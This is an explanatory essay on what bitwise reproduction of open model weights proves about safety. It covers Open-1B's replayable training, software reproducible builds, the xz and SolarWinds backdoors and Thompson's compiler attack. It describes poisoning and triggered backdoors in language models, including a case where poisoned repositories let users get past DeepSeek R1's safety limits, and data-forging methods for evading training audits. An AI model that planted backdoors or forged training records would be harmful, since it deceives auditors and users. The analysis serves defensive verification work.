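# What Bitwise Reproduction of Open Model Weights Would and Would Not Establish About Safety

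## What it means to reproduce a model bit for bit

A trained language model is a large file of numbers. Reproducing it bit for bit means running the training again from the published data and code and getting exactly the same file. Programmers already apply this standard to ordinary software, where a build counts as reproducible if anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical program. For large neural networks, it long seemed infeasible. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, assumed that hardware noise prevents any two training runs from producing the same numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, then exactly matched training runs of GPT-2, a small language model, across three types of NVIDIA graphics chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026),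 in *OPEN-1B*, released a model that lets outsiders recompute each of its pretraining steps on ordinary hardware and compare the result with the original.

A bit-for-bit match is strong evidence about a model's origin but much weaker evidence that the model is safe to use.

### The parts of a training run

The numbers in the file are the model's *weights*. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of which number multiplies what, they determine the output for any given input; the Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition*, defines them in much the same way. Open-1B has 1.61 billion of them. To set the weights, a developer starts from random values, takes a small batch of text, measures how badly the model predicts that text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation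 of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, write one such step as

θᵢ₊₁ = θᵢ − η ∇L(Bᵢ; θᵢ)

where θᵢ stands for the weights after i steps, Bᵢ for the batch, L for the prediction error, ∇L for the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. Then the developer repeats it, many thousands of times. One GPT-2 model that Choi and colleagues trained, with 124 million weights, took 18,000 steps over about 8.8 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

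The *corpus* is the full body of text that supplies the batches. For that GPT-2 run it was OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The *recipe* is everything else that determines the outcome. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) includes the training code, settings such as η, the random numbers the machines actually draw, the software libraries down to the compiler version, and the hardware down to the wiring between machines.

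Developers train models in stages. In *pretraining*, which often takes weeks, the model learns to continue documents by working through general text. Given a question, it may continue with three more questions. *Post-training* turns this model into an assistant that replies, using smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as sample answers and people's ratings of answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

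*Poison* is training data that somebody has placed or altered so that the model learns something its users would not want. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was trained on the text, and users could then get past its safety limits. Pliny needed no access to the company. Poisoning post-training data usually requires an insider, since most of that data is private, but an insider can study the company's filters first.

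A *backdoor* is unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that normally writes sound code but adds bugs an attacker can exploit when the input uses the naming style of US federal contractors. The trigger could also be an everyday phrase or a random string of letters. Testers who never include the trigger see an ordinary model, which is a large part of why people turn to the training record for reassurance.

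### Training as a function

All of this fits in one line:

W = T(D, C, s, E)

Training can be written as W = T(D, C, s, E), where T is the whole training procedure and W is the final set of weights. D is the training corpus, and C is the code and its settings. The random choices, s, include the starting weights and the shuffling of the documents. E is the arithmetic environment, which consists of the number format, the rounding rules and the order in which the machines add numbers. C, s and E together make up the recipe. Once a developer fixes all four inputs, T always produces the same W.

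Choi and colleagues wrote nearly the same expression in 2023, but with a term for irreducible noise in place of E. A checker using their version could test only whether two sets of weights were close. Treating the arithmetic as a controlled input instead of noise makes an exact comparison possible.

Suppose a second party now computes T from the published inputs and gets the same W. The two parties can confirm this without exchanging the full file by comparing *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if any bit changes. A match shows that the published inputs suffice to produce these weights. If the developer had secretly added a document to D, changed a working line of C, or edited the weights by hand afterwards, the recomputed hash would almost certainly differ. But T works the same way on a poisoned corpus as on a clean one, so a match gives no information about what D contains or what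 a model with weights W will do.

Post-training needs a separate equation because it starts from W instead of from random numbers: W′ = T′(W, D′, C′, s′, E′). If a developer publishes everything about pretraining and nothing about post-training, outsiders cannot check this second equation, which produces W′, the model that people use.

### Why ordinary reruns differ

Simply rerunning a training script on another machine will usually produce different weights because of rounding. Computers store most of these numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of addition matters. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. In another example from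 the post, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders produces 102 different totals. A graphics chip divides each long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of chip divide it differently. The last digits therefore differ after a single training step, and because the next step starts from those digits, the two runs drift apart.

Bitwise reproduction is easier on one machine. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on one chip and got identical bits every time. Hall, Zhou and Liang say that *Levanter*, a Stanford codebase for training models, produces identical runs when the code and hardware configuration are the same. This property, called *determinism*, is weaker than reproduction across different hardware. Srivastava and colleagues held the software version, random seed and deterministic settings fixed, but runs on three types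 of NVIDIA chip still diverged until they added a method for keeping the rounding consistent. Auditors seldom own a cluster identical to the developer's, so an audit needs reproduction across different hardware. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, achieved this for 200 training steps of an eight-billion-weight model on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and Open-1B's developers built a whole pretraining run on this property.

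### Degrees of openness

Releases called "open" permit very different checks. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) sorts models by what their developers publish, and Donaghy and colleagues add a further level at the top. Three levels matter for reproduction.

| Level | What the developer publishes | What an outsider can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | The weights and the code to run them | Test the model's behaviour and modify it | Llama 2, DeepSeek-R1 |
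| Open data with code | Also the corpus, the training code and the settings | Search the corpus; train a similar model | OLMo, Pythia |
| Replayable training | Also exact arithmetic rules, saved training states and their hashes | Recompute steps and compare them bit for bit | Open-1B |

A hash is useful even when only the weights are open. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums (called hashes here) to guard against an attacker who swaps the real weights for a poisoned set. The check shows that two files are identical, but not how the original was made.

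The Open Source Initiative's definition falls between open weights and open data with code. It requires weights, code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, but not the data itself, which developers often cannot legally redistribute. Hatta points out that a substantially equivalent dataset will not give identical weights. Even if a developer publishes all 17 components that the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework lists for a complete release, outsiders can still be unable to rebuild the same model, because the exact arithmetic used in training is not fixed.

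### Who relies on a match

Reproduction usually matters most to people who could not have trained the model themselves. Srivastava and colleagues imagine an education start-up that pays a company with more computing power to adapt a large model to its teaching material. The start-up worries that the trainer might add documents that spread misinformation, plant a backdoor with a political slant, or cut the training short to save money. Each of these would depart from what the start-up ordered, so an auditor who reran the job exactly would catch it.

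A government agency that adopts a finished public model wants to know whether it can use the model without harmful surprises. Unlike the start-up in the example, which chose its own data, the agency chose neither the corpus nor the recipe, so learning that the developer followed them faithfully does much less to answer its question. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Ernst & Young figure that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and they worry about intelligence analysts and policymakers who rely on a compromised system.

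The agency will not do the checking either. Hatta expects that few users will ever retrain a model, and proposes that independent bodies do it and publish the hashes. A complete rerun is a heavy burden even for them. Choi and colleagues note that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. A more practical method is *replay*, which means recomputing one or more training steps from a saved state and comparing the result with the published one. The agency will probably receive the outcome only as a label that reads "verified".

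### Five claims in one label

That label can stand for at least five different claims:

1. The weights follow from the published corpus and recipe.
2. The developer used nothing undisclosed.
3. The corpus is benign.
4. The recipe is benign.
5. The model behaves safely where its user deploys it.

A bitwise match bears directly on claims 1 and 2 only. The cases that follow test claims 3, 4 and 5.

Claims 1 and 2 are equivalent for an honest developer, but a dishonest one can try to make one true without the other by finding a second set of inputs that leads to the same weights. The crudest method, which Choi and colleagues describe, is to declare the finished weights as the "random" starting point, so that no training remains to check. They propose deriving the random seed from a hash of the corpus. Changing one bit of one document then completely changes both the starting weights and the order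 of the data, so the developer cannot arrange them in advance.

Data forging is a subtler way to cheat. The forger replaces a batch they want to hide in the training record with a harmless one that produces almost the same training step, then blames the small discrepancy on hardware noise. This works only if the checker tolerates some error. Suliman and colleagues measured the error in honest reruns and found that existing forgeries produce far larger errors, often by several orders of magnitude. If the checker tolerates no error, the forger needs a different batch that gives an identical step. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding one is computationally infeasible even for very simple models, but this is a conjecture based on an analysis of fully connected networks. Claim 2 therefore depends on the match, a check on the starting point, and the apparent difficulty of exact forgery.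 That is still much stronger support than approximate checking provides. Choi and colleagues concede that their own protocol, which accepts near matches, can miss small additions of data and cannot yet detect an inserted backdoor.

The exactness of the match makes no difference to claim 3. Hatta names poisoned training data as a reason to want reproducible models, arguing that nobody can audit a trillion weights by reading them and that the only available audit is to verify that the claimed inputs produce the claimed output. But a poisoned web page in the published corpus is one of the claimed inputs, so the replay includes it and the hashes still match. Donaghy and colleagues are more careful when they say that an audit can expose backdoors planted with *undisclosed* data, but they go too far in adding that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Recomputing the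 weights lets the auditor be certain which text went in, but it doesn't show what the model learned from that text.

Claim 4 has the same gap. A recipe can openly include a harmful setting, and a replay will repeat it. For example, a setting might train the model on far more data from one dubious source than a casual reader of the code would realize.

Claim 5 concerns factors outside the equation. The agency will give the model instructions, connect it to the agency's documents and tools, and run it on the agency's machines, and none of these is an input to T. Even if no one tampers with the training or the text, training can also produce a model that confidently states a wrong drug dose, and every replay will reproduce that model.

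## The xz backdoor and the limits of reproducible software builds

Programmers write software as human-readable source code, which a *compiler* translates into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Most people install only the binary. *Free software activities in March 2024* (2024), a developer's monthly update, explains that although anyone may inspect the source of an open program, a third party can still insert malicious code into the binary when the program is compiled or distributed. *Reproducible builds* address this risk by having independent parties compile the same source with the same tools and check that their binaries match the published one.

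Small incidental differences, such as a timestamp in the output or the order in which a disk lists its files, prevent two builds from matching. Debian, a Linux operating system assembled from thousands of packages, began removing them in 2013 and could reproduce more than 90% of its packages by July 2017.

Reproducible builds catch attacks on the binary. The SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, was of this kind. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how malware on the company's build server waited for the compiler to start, replaced one source file of the Orion network-monitoring product with a backdoored version, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the compromised build and sent it to customers as an update (Krebs on Security, 2021).

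Whoever repeats such a build has to use a machine that the attacker does not control. In the blog post *Reproducible Builds* (2024), the maintainer of the Rust programming language in the openSUSE distribution doubts that the practice would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the infected hosts would all have produced the same infected binary. That is true of a second build on the same server, but a clean server working from the original source file would have produced a different binary. Wheeler recommends independent rebuilds for this kind of attack in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Orion's source code was not public, though, so SolarWinds would have had to arrange the check itself.

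The openSUSE maintainer also repeats security researcher Tavis Ormandy's objection that to check a binary you must first build your own trusted copy, and then you might as well use that copy. The objection is fair for someone who checks alone, but it has less force when a few parties rebuild on behalf of the many who can't. Hatta proposes the same arrangement for models.

The post's tally of past attacks is harder to rebut. Of 78 attacks on a public list, the maintainer counts three that reproducible builds might have caught, and 30 in which the attacker put malicious code into the source. Poisoning a training corpus is much more like these source attacks.

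### How the xz backdoor worked

xz Utils is a free compression package that Linux distributions use to pack and unpack other software. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) traces how a contributor called Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, gained control over it. Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in 2021. In 2022 another account, Jigar Kumar, complained about slow releases and put pressure on Collin, who mentioned that Jia Tan would have a bigger role in future. By December Jia Tan was merging changes alone. The next year Jia Tan became the project's contact at OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, and persuaded its staff to leave out of the xz tests a feature that the backdoor would later need.

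In late February 2024, Jia Tan added two files to the test data in the project's public repository, which holds its code and the history of every change. Version 5.6.0 was released a day later, and an account named Hans Jansen pressed Debian to adopt it.

Most of the backdoor was disguised in the two test files. A compression program needs odd-looking compressed files for its tests, so these attracted no attention. The instructions for unpacking them were in an altered build script that Jia Tan put only in the release archive, the bundle of files that a maintainer uploads for distributions to compile. When a distribution compiled from the archive, the altered script decoded one test file into another script. That script extracted compiled code from the other test file and linked it into liblzma, the library at the centre of xz.

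sshd, the program that accepts remote logins, loads liblzma indirectly on Debian and Fedora. The backdoor replaced a function that sshd uses to check login keys. Anyone with one particular private key could then run commands on the machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft who was not part of the xz project, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on Debian test systems were using too much processor time. Login attempts that had taken 0.3 seconds now took 0.8. He first suspected Debian's own package, then traced the delay to liblzma and from there to the upstream project. He published the finding on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Few distributions had yet shipped the bad versions outside pre-releases. The malicious code installed itself only when a Debian or RPM package was being built on 64-bit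 x86 Linux, and Freund suspects that the attacker added the packaging condition to make the backdoor harder to investigate.

### Two meanings of "source"

The openSUSE maintainer says reproducible builds would not have caught the xz backdoor, because rebuilding from the same compromised files would have given "two identical compromised binaries". *On the critical path to implant backdoors* makes the same point, that a reproducible build from a compromised archive does not help.

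Malka (2025) argues in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that a different comparison could have worked. Malka develops NixOS, a distribution that shipped the malicious version. Its maintainers usually prefer to build from the snapshots of a project's repository that GitHub generates automatically, but they could not do so for xz because building from the repository requires autoconf, and building autoconf requires xz. Using the xz maintainer's archive avoids this circular dependency because it already contains the files that autoconf would have generated.

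Malka proposes building xz from the archive as before, finishing the basic tools, and then building xz again from GitHub's snapshot. If the archive contains nothing that changes the result, the two copies of liblzma should be identical, as they were for a normal version.

Malka then tried the backdoored version, and the copies were again identical. The backdoor installs itself only during Debian or RPM package builds, which NixOS does not run. The builds differed once Malka set a variable, RPM_ARCH, to satisfy that condition. The library built from the archive was 258 kilobytes and the one from the repository was 210, and a listing of the names in each showed that the larger one had an extra function, which analysts had already tied to the backdoor. Malka concedes that the article's title is "a little bit catchy", since the comparison would not have revealed the backdoor on NixOS itself.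 It would have done so on a distribution that built RPM packages, if that distribution had run it.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they mean different things by "source". The critics mean the files the distribution gave its compiler, here the release archive, while Malka means the repository, obtained separately. The critics are therefore comparing two builds of the same archive, which will match even if the archive is malicious, whereas Malka compares a build of the archive with a build of the repository made with the same procedure. Programmers also disagree about the word. In *A backdoor in xz*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, ras (2024) denies that a repository and its history count as source code.

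Malka rejects the simpler check of comparing the archive directly with the repository, without compiling anything, because legitimate archives often differ from their repositories, usually by including manual pages and generated scripts. Distributions still rely heavily on archives made by maintainers. In a preliminary look at about 61 Debian packages important to internet servers, *On the critical path to implant backdoors* found only ten that used the automatically generated snapshot. Checking how a maintainer made an archive is also laborious. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* describes a failed attempt to regenerate the archive of xz 5.8.1, which was released after the attack. The maintainer's exact tool versions were too hard to reconstruct.

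Malka's check would have missed the backdoor if Jia Tan had put the altered build script in the public repository, and this weakness matters for models. Both test files were already in the repository, so both builds contained them. The builds differed because the script was missing from the repository. In *Conclusions from CVE-2024-3094 (libxz disaster)*, a discussion among developers of the OpenWrt router system, one participant warns that a repository is no safer than an archive when the upstream maintainer is hostile. Another replies that building from the repository at least ensures that the changes that go into the program are the ones reviewers saw. This is why Jia Tan hid the script in the archive, since anyone following the project's changes could have seen it in the repository.

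Reproducibility did help after the discovery. Some of Debian's build machines had been running the backdoored xz while they compiled other packages, and nobody knew whether it had tampered with those packages. The Reproducible Builds project (2024) reports that its contributor Vagrant Cascadian rebuilt recent Debian security updates and found that every one tested was identical to the published version. This gave Debian some confidence that the builds were sound.

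On the day of the disclosure, Patrakov (2024) compared two xz packages from the Arch Linux distribution, one supposedly vulnerable and the other supposedly fixed. Their machine instructions were the same, so Patrakov concluded that "either both are trojaned, or none". The comparison could not show which was true, so Patrakov checked the attacker's script, saw that it required a Debian or RPM build, and judged that neither package had the backdoor.

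### When the compiler carries the backdoor

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains why we shouldn't assume the compiler is trustworthy, as we have so far. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, started from the fact that the C compiler is itself written in C, so each new version needs an older compiler binary to compile it.

A compiler binary can therefore contain information that is no longer in its source. Suppose a programmer wants C to accept "\v" as the symbol for a vertical tab. The existing compiler does not recognise the symbol, so the programmer first writes its numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary recognises "\v". The programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with "\v", and each later binary will get the value from the binary that compiled it. Thompson describes this as having to "train"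 the compiler.

Thompson used the same trick to hide a backdoor. He first added code to the compiler that recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it also accepted a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second piece of code that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both additions into the compiled binary. He compiled this version once, installed the binary, and deleted both additions from the source. From then on, clean source produced an infected compiler, which produced an infected login program.

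Ordinary reproducible builds would miss this because everyone who compiles the clean source with the infected binary gets the same infected result. Wheeler cites Thompson's later account as evidence that the attack ran on real machines, though Thompson never released the compiler to outsiders. A bug made the binary grow by a byte each time someone recompiled it, and the users noticed the growth but apparently didn't realise what it meant.

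David A. Wheeler's answer, *diverse double-compiling*, grew out of a short suggestion by Henry Spencer. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler, A, is supposed to have compiled itself from its published source, S. The checker needs a second compiler, T, that has a different origin and can compile S.

1. Compile S with A, and confirm that the result is A again. An infected compiler passes this test too. It only shows that the process is repeatable.
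2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. A and B will usually have very different bits, because two compilers translate the same program into different machine code.
3. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful compilation of S, then A and B are the same program in different machine code, so they must give the same output for the same input. Compiling S with A produces A, so compiling S with B should produce an identical binary, C. If A contains a Trojan that is absent from S, T is unlikely to insert it into B. B then compiles S faithfully, so C lacks the Trojan and does not match A.

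The method relies on T not containing the same Trojan, or another that affects this job. T may be slow or poor at everything else. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance, while the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate Trojan. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building others, later compiled it on three distributions with three major versions of GCC and got the same binary each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the three checks shared so much software.

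If a compiler passes the test, people can judge it by reading its source and need not decipher its binary, but it is not necessarily benign. Wheeler's example is a Microsoft compiler that, as people discovered in 2016, quietly added usage-reporting calls to the programs it built. The test would not typically detect such calls.

*Bootstrappable builds* reduce the amount of ready-made binary that anyone has to trust. The Guix distribution can start from a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to inspect, and use it to build increasingly capable tools until it reaches a modern compiler. Malka's check still depends on trusting existing binaries, because the suspect xz helps to unpack the tools that later build its replacement, and Malka has to assume that it does not tamper with them.

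### From source code to a training corpus

A model auditor should replay the training run on machines outside the developer's control, ideally with chips from a different manufacturer, for the same reason that Wheeler wants a second compiler.

The source of the auditor's corpus also matters. Developers commonly convert documents into tokens and pack them into large files before training. An auditor who downloads the packed files and replays the run is like a distribution that rebuilt xz from its release archive. The weights may match even if the packed files contain pages missing from the developer's listed documents. Malka's remedy would be to collect those documents independently, repeat the packing, and compare the results. Some components are supplied already built, as Thompson's compiler was, such as a closed arithmetic library or a teacher model that wrote part of the corpus. A replay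 reuses these components without checking them.

The analogy fails when somebody has to read the source. An engineer who finds the extra lines in xz's build script can follow them one command at a time and see that they decode a test file and run the result. A legitimate build doesn't need to do that, so the engineer can tell that the lines are malicious. But someone reading a training corpus can understand every sentence and still not know what the model will learn. How a batch changes the weights depends on their current values, which depend on all the earlier batches, so the same web page can change the weights differently early and late in a run.

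The two test files are the part of xz most like a training corpus, because they were data that people couldn't interpret by reading. himi (2024), in another LWN comment, *A backdoor in xz*, suggests generating such files from a description that people can read. Someone replied in the same thread that a readable description can still generate a hostile file. Analysts of xz could at least run the decoding steps and examine the resulting code, whereas the equivalent step for a corpus is the training run, which produces another file of numbers.

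A mismatch between model weights is also less informative than one between software builds. When Malka's two libraries differed, a standard tool pointed to the added function. Two training runs that differ by a single document can end up with differences across all their weights, with no named part for an investigator to inspect.

Software engineers can also restrict which files a build may read. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) presents Foreman, a tool that warns when one phase of a build reads files that belong to another. Given a rule that compiling xz should not involve its test directory, Foreman flagged exactly the two poisoned files, with no information about the backdoor. The rule works because a compiler does not need to read test data. A training run, however, has to read the whole corpus, so an auditor cannot identify a poisoned page from the fact that the run read it.

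## Open-1B: a training run anyone can replay

An auditor who wants to know exactly what went into a model needs the whole corpus and a way to recompute the training. In September 2026, the machine-learning company Gensyn released the corpus and training code for Open-1B, along with a hash for every training step and a checkpoint (a copy of the training state) for every hundredth step. Donaghy and colleagues trained the model for 80,957 steps on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 chips in six rented machines. The included audit program can repeat a step on a single NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and check the result against the published hash.

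The original run split each step among 48 chips, while the audit computes each step on one device. The hashes match only if that device processes the same text and rounds every intermediate result the same way.

### Getting different chips to round alike

RepOps, Gensyn's library of arithmetic routines, prevents rounding differences between devices by adding the numbers in every sum in one fixed order, even where another order would be faster on a given chip. Chips can still produce different results for several less familiar reasons, and RepOps needs a rule for each.

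Neural networks constantly compute a × b + c. Some programs do this in a single instruction and round once at the end, while others round the product and then round again after the addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. Rounding once gives 0.0088, but rounding the product to 5.61 first gives 0.01. The software that translates code for each chip chooses between these methods automatically, so RepOps makes every device round twice.

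Very small numbers cause a different problem because devices handle them differently. Floating-point formats have a range of values just above zero, called *subnormals*, which have fewer digits of precision and are slow to compute with. Apple's graphics chips replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's chips and ordinary processors keep them by default. RepOps replaces them with zero on every device to match the least capable one.

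Even division needs a fixed method, because different processors can get different results. If they kept only three digits, an ordinary processor dividing 8 by 3 would get 2.67, while an NVIDIA chip would compute 1/3 as 0.333, multiply it by 8, and get 2.66. Open-1B's software computes every average the second way.

Random numbers also vary between devices. Two brands of chip produce different numbers from the same seed because they use different generators, and on an NVIDIA chip the numbers also depend on how the chip divides up the work. RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the millionth number is the same on any device, even one that hasn't calculated the earlier numbers. All of Open-1B's randomness, including its starting weights, comes from the seed 42, so an auditor can recompute those weights as well.

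### Keeping the data and the sums in order

Open-1B's training text forms a single numbered sequence that depends only on the seed and the list of corpus files. In other training software, the batches usually also depend on the number of chips, so a run on 48 chips and a replay on one would use different batches. For Open-1B, one random generator picks which of four source datasets supplies the next document, and two more shuffle the files in each dataset and the documents in each file. The software joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens, which the chips then divide up. With 48 chips, the first takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. With 24, it would take windows 0, 24, 48 and so on, but each step would still use the same windows.

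Each chip then computes a *gradient*, the ∇L of the training equation, for its own share of the text, and the cluster averages the results. NVIDIA's standard communication library chooses the order of these additions to suit the layout of the cluster. When Donaghy and colleagues repeated its sums on one device, the answers agreed to about one part in a hundred billion. That is not close enough for the hashes to match, so they wrote their own routines. Within each machine, the software adds the eight chips' gradients in numerical order. Between machines it works in pairs. If g₁ to g₆ are the totals from the six machines, it computes

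((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

and a replay has to keep these brackets.

To replay one step from the main part of the run, the audit program does the following:

1. It loads the weights, the running averages of past gradients that the training method uses, and the current position in the text.
2. It rebuilds the step's 1,152 windows, about 4.7 million tokens.
3. It takes the place of each of the 48 chips in turn and computes that chip's gradient from six small batches.
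4. It adds the gradients in the cluster's order, moving partial sums to disk when it does not need them.
5. It updates the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

### What reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with PyTorch, the usual toolkit for training neural networks, on the same six machines and the same model. They report a slowdown of about five times with hashing switched off. The released run hashed its state at every step, which took about 6 of a typical step's 28 seconds and brought the slowdown nearer to seven times.

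| Version | Tokens per second | Times slower than PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, 16-bit floating point | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit floating point | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| Reproducible, mostly 8-bit whole numbers | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| The same, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |

Open-1B took 27.8 days of training over 29.5 calendar days. PyTorch would have taken about four days. The slow network between the machines slowed PyTorch more than RepOps, and on a single machine RepOps took 6.8 times as long as PyTorch even without hashing. Gensyn expects to eliminate almost all of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs, but RepOps's arithmetic would still be slower.

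The training speed limited how much text the team could use. OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on four trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. It averages 31.9 across ten benchmarks, against 25.4 for Open-1B. The gap is widest on trivia questions, where OLMo 2 1B scores 50.1 and Open-1B 30.0. On MMLU, a four-option exam in many subjects, both score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Open-1B does better on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, scoring 36.2 against 26.1 for OLMo 2 1B.

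The number format also mattered. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design in PyTorch with 16-bit numbers, on the same text in the same order. The two models' final prediction errors differed by about 0.2, which corresponds to a 22% difference in the probability they typically gave the correct next token.

### How many replays make an audit

One device cannot realistically replay all of the training. At the speed per chip that Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single machine, one H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. A laptop would take much longer. Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors each check a few steps, so that together they cover the run.

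Replaying individual steps is less reliable than it sounds unless every step is covered. Suppose exactly one step is false, meaning that the published state after it does not follow from the state before it. Every later step will still replay correctly, because each replay starts from a published state that already contains the change. Only someone who replays the false step will notice. An auditor who checks k different steps at random finds it with probability k/80,957. Checking 1,000 steps gives a 1.2% chance, and a 95% chance requires checking about 76,900.

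Random checks are more likely to catch a developer who cheats often. If 100 steps were false, 1,000 random checks would find at least one about 71% of the time. But a dishonest developer needs only one false step, since nothing limits how much the weights can change in a step that nobody replays. A crude substitution might show up as a jump between two checkpoints, but a small edit might not. Auditors with little time should probably start with the last few steps, because there is the least training left to undo a change made there.

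If volunteers choose steps at random without coordinating, they also repeat one another's work. After 80,957 random replays, they would have covered only about 63% of the steps. For a run of N steps, the expected number of replays needed to cover everything is

N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

which comes to about 960,000 for Open-1B. A public list of the steps still to do would cut that to 80,957.

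Gensyn published the full state only at every hundredth step, so an auditor who wants to check step 4,351 has to start from the checkpoint at 4,300 and replay 51 steps. It makes more sense to assign whole stretches of 100 steps. There are 810 of these, including a short one at the end, and each would take an H100 about a day. Volunteers who picked stretches at random would need roughly 5,900 attempts to cover them all.

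Anyone who relies on the combined result must also trust the people who report the matches. A developer could pose as many auditors by signing up under different names, then use one of them to approve the false step. Having several unrelated people check every stretch would reduce this risk, but each extra check adds work.

### Who has audited it so far

Donaghy and colleagues report only their own check of the run. Engineering problems interrupted the training, so they completed it in seven segments, restarting each time from the latest checkpoint. Each restart repeated the steps between that checkpoint and the interruption, and the team confirmed that the hashes from both attempts matched. With six restarts and a checkpoint every 100 steps, this probably covered fewer than 600 steps, or under 1% of the run. The restarts apparently ran on the same cluster, so the matching hashes are mainly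 evidence of determinism. The paper does not report replaying any Open-1B step on a single device, as an outside auditor would.

Outsiders could audit Open-1B, but it would be premature to call it audited. No outside auditor appears to have published a result, and there seems to be no public count of audited steps. In mid-November 2026, Gensyn's home page did not list Open-1B among its recent news or research.

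### Other ways to check a training run

Before exact replay was practical, researchers tried to make approximate checks good enough. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning*, in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals and a checker recomputes some of the training between saves, accepting it if the results are close. Srivastava and colleagues object that other researchers have forged such proofs by exploiting the allowance for error. Saving the weights at every step would shrink the allowance, but by their estimate it would take more than 140 times the storage of their own method, which keeps hashes and a log of rounding decisions.

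*Proof-of-training-data*, the protocol of Choi and colleagues, also examines the text. For a short time after a training step, a model usually predicts the text it has just seen a little better than other text, and a checker can look for this effect in the saved weights. Srivastava and colleagues point out that the effect may not always occur and the method covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a correct answer.

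Their own method gets exact matches even though different chips may add numbers in different orders. The trainer computes with extra digits, rounds the result, and records which way it rounded whenever a value was close to a rounding boundary. The auditor copies those decisions. RepOps needs no such record because its results already agree, but it is slower.

Exact results also make disputes easy to settle. Suppose two parties each run the whole job and end with different weights. They compare hashes at the midpoint, then at the middle of whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. For a run as long as Open-1B's, 17 comparisons are enough to find the first disputed step, and a judge has to recompute only that step. Gensyn's *Verde* is a protocol for settling such disputes. Gensyn wants anyone to be able to sell computing power, so its customers need a way to check work done on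 strangers' machines. RepOps ensures that machines that run the job correctly produce identical results. *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators* (Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues, 2026), a poster on this work, won the Best Poster award at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

The quick search requires two complete runs. No second run of Open-1B is known, so its auditors have to look for a false step one segment of training at a time.

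A looser kind of reproduction can reveal faults that exact replay misses. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained an Allen Institute model from scratch, using different software and Google's own chips. They judged the match by the model's results on tests of material kept out of its training. Their weights are almost certainly different from the originals, so the exercise cannot show whether the Allen Institute used an undisclosed document, but it is evidence that the results don't depend on a mistake in one piece of software.

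Donaghy and colleagues made a mistake of that kind in an earlier run. Their 8-bit code wrongly set some gradients to zero, and other parts of the model grew steadily to compensate. The team noticed the drift after about 116 billion tokens and fixed the code. If they had missed it, an auditor using the same code would have reproduced the fault, and every hash would have matched. Someone who trained the same design with other software might have noticed the difference.

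### Arithmetic that auditors can run but perhaps not read

The Open-1B paper describes the RepOps library as proprietary. It explains the library's main rules and says the training code and audit program are public, but an auditor also needs to know whether the arithmetic routines are open to inspection.

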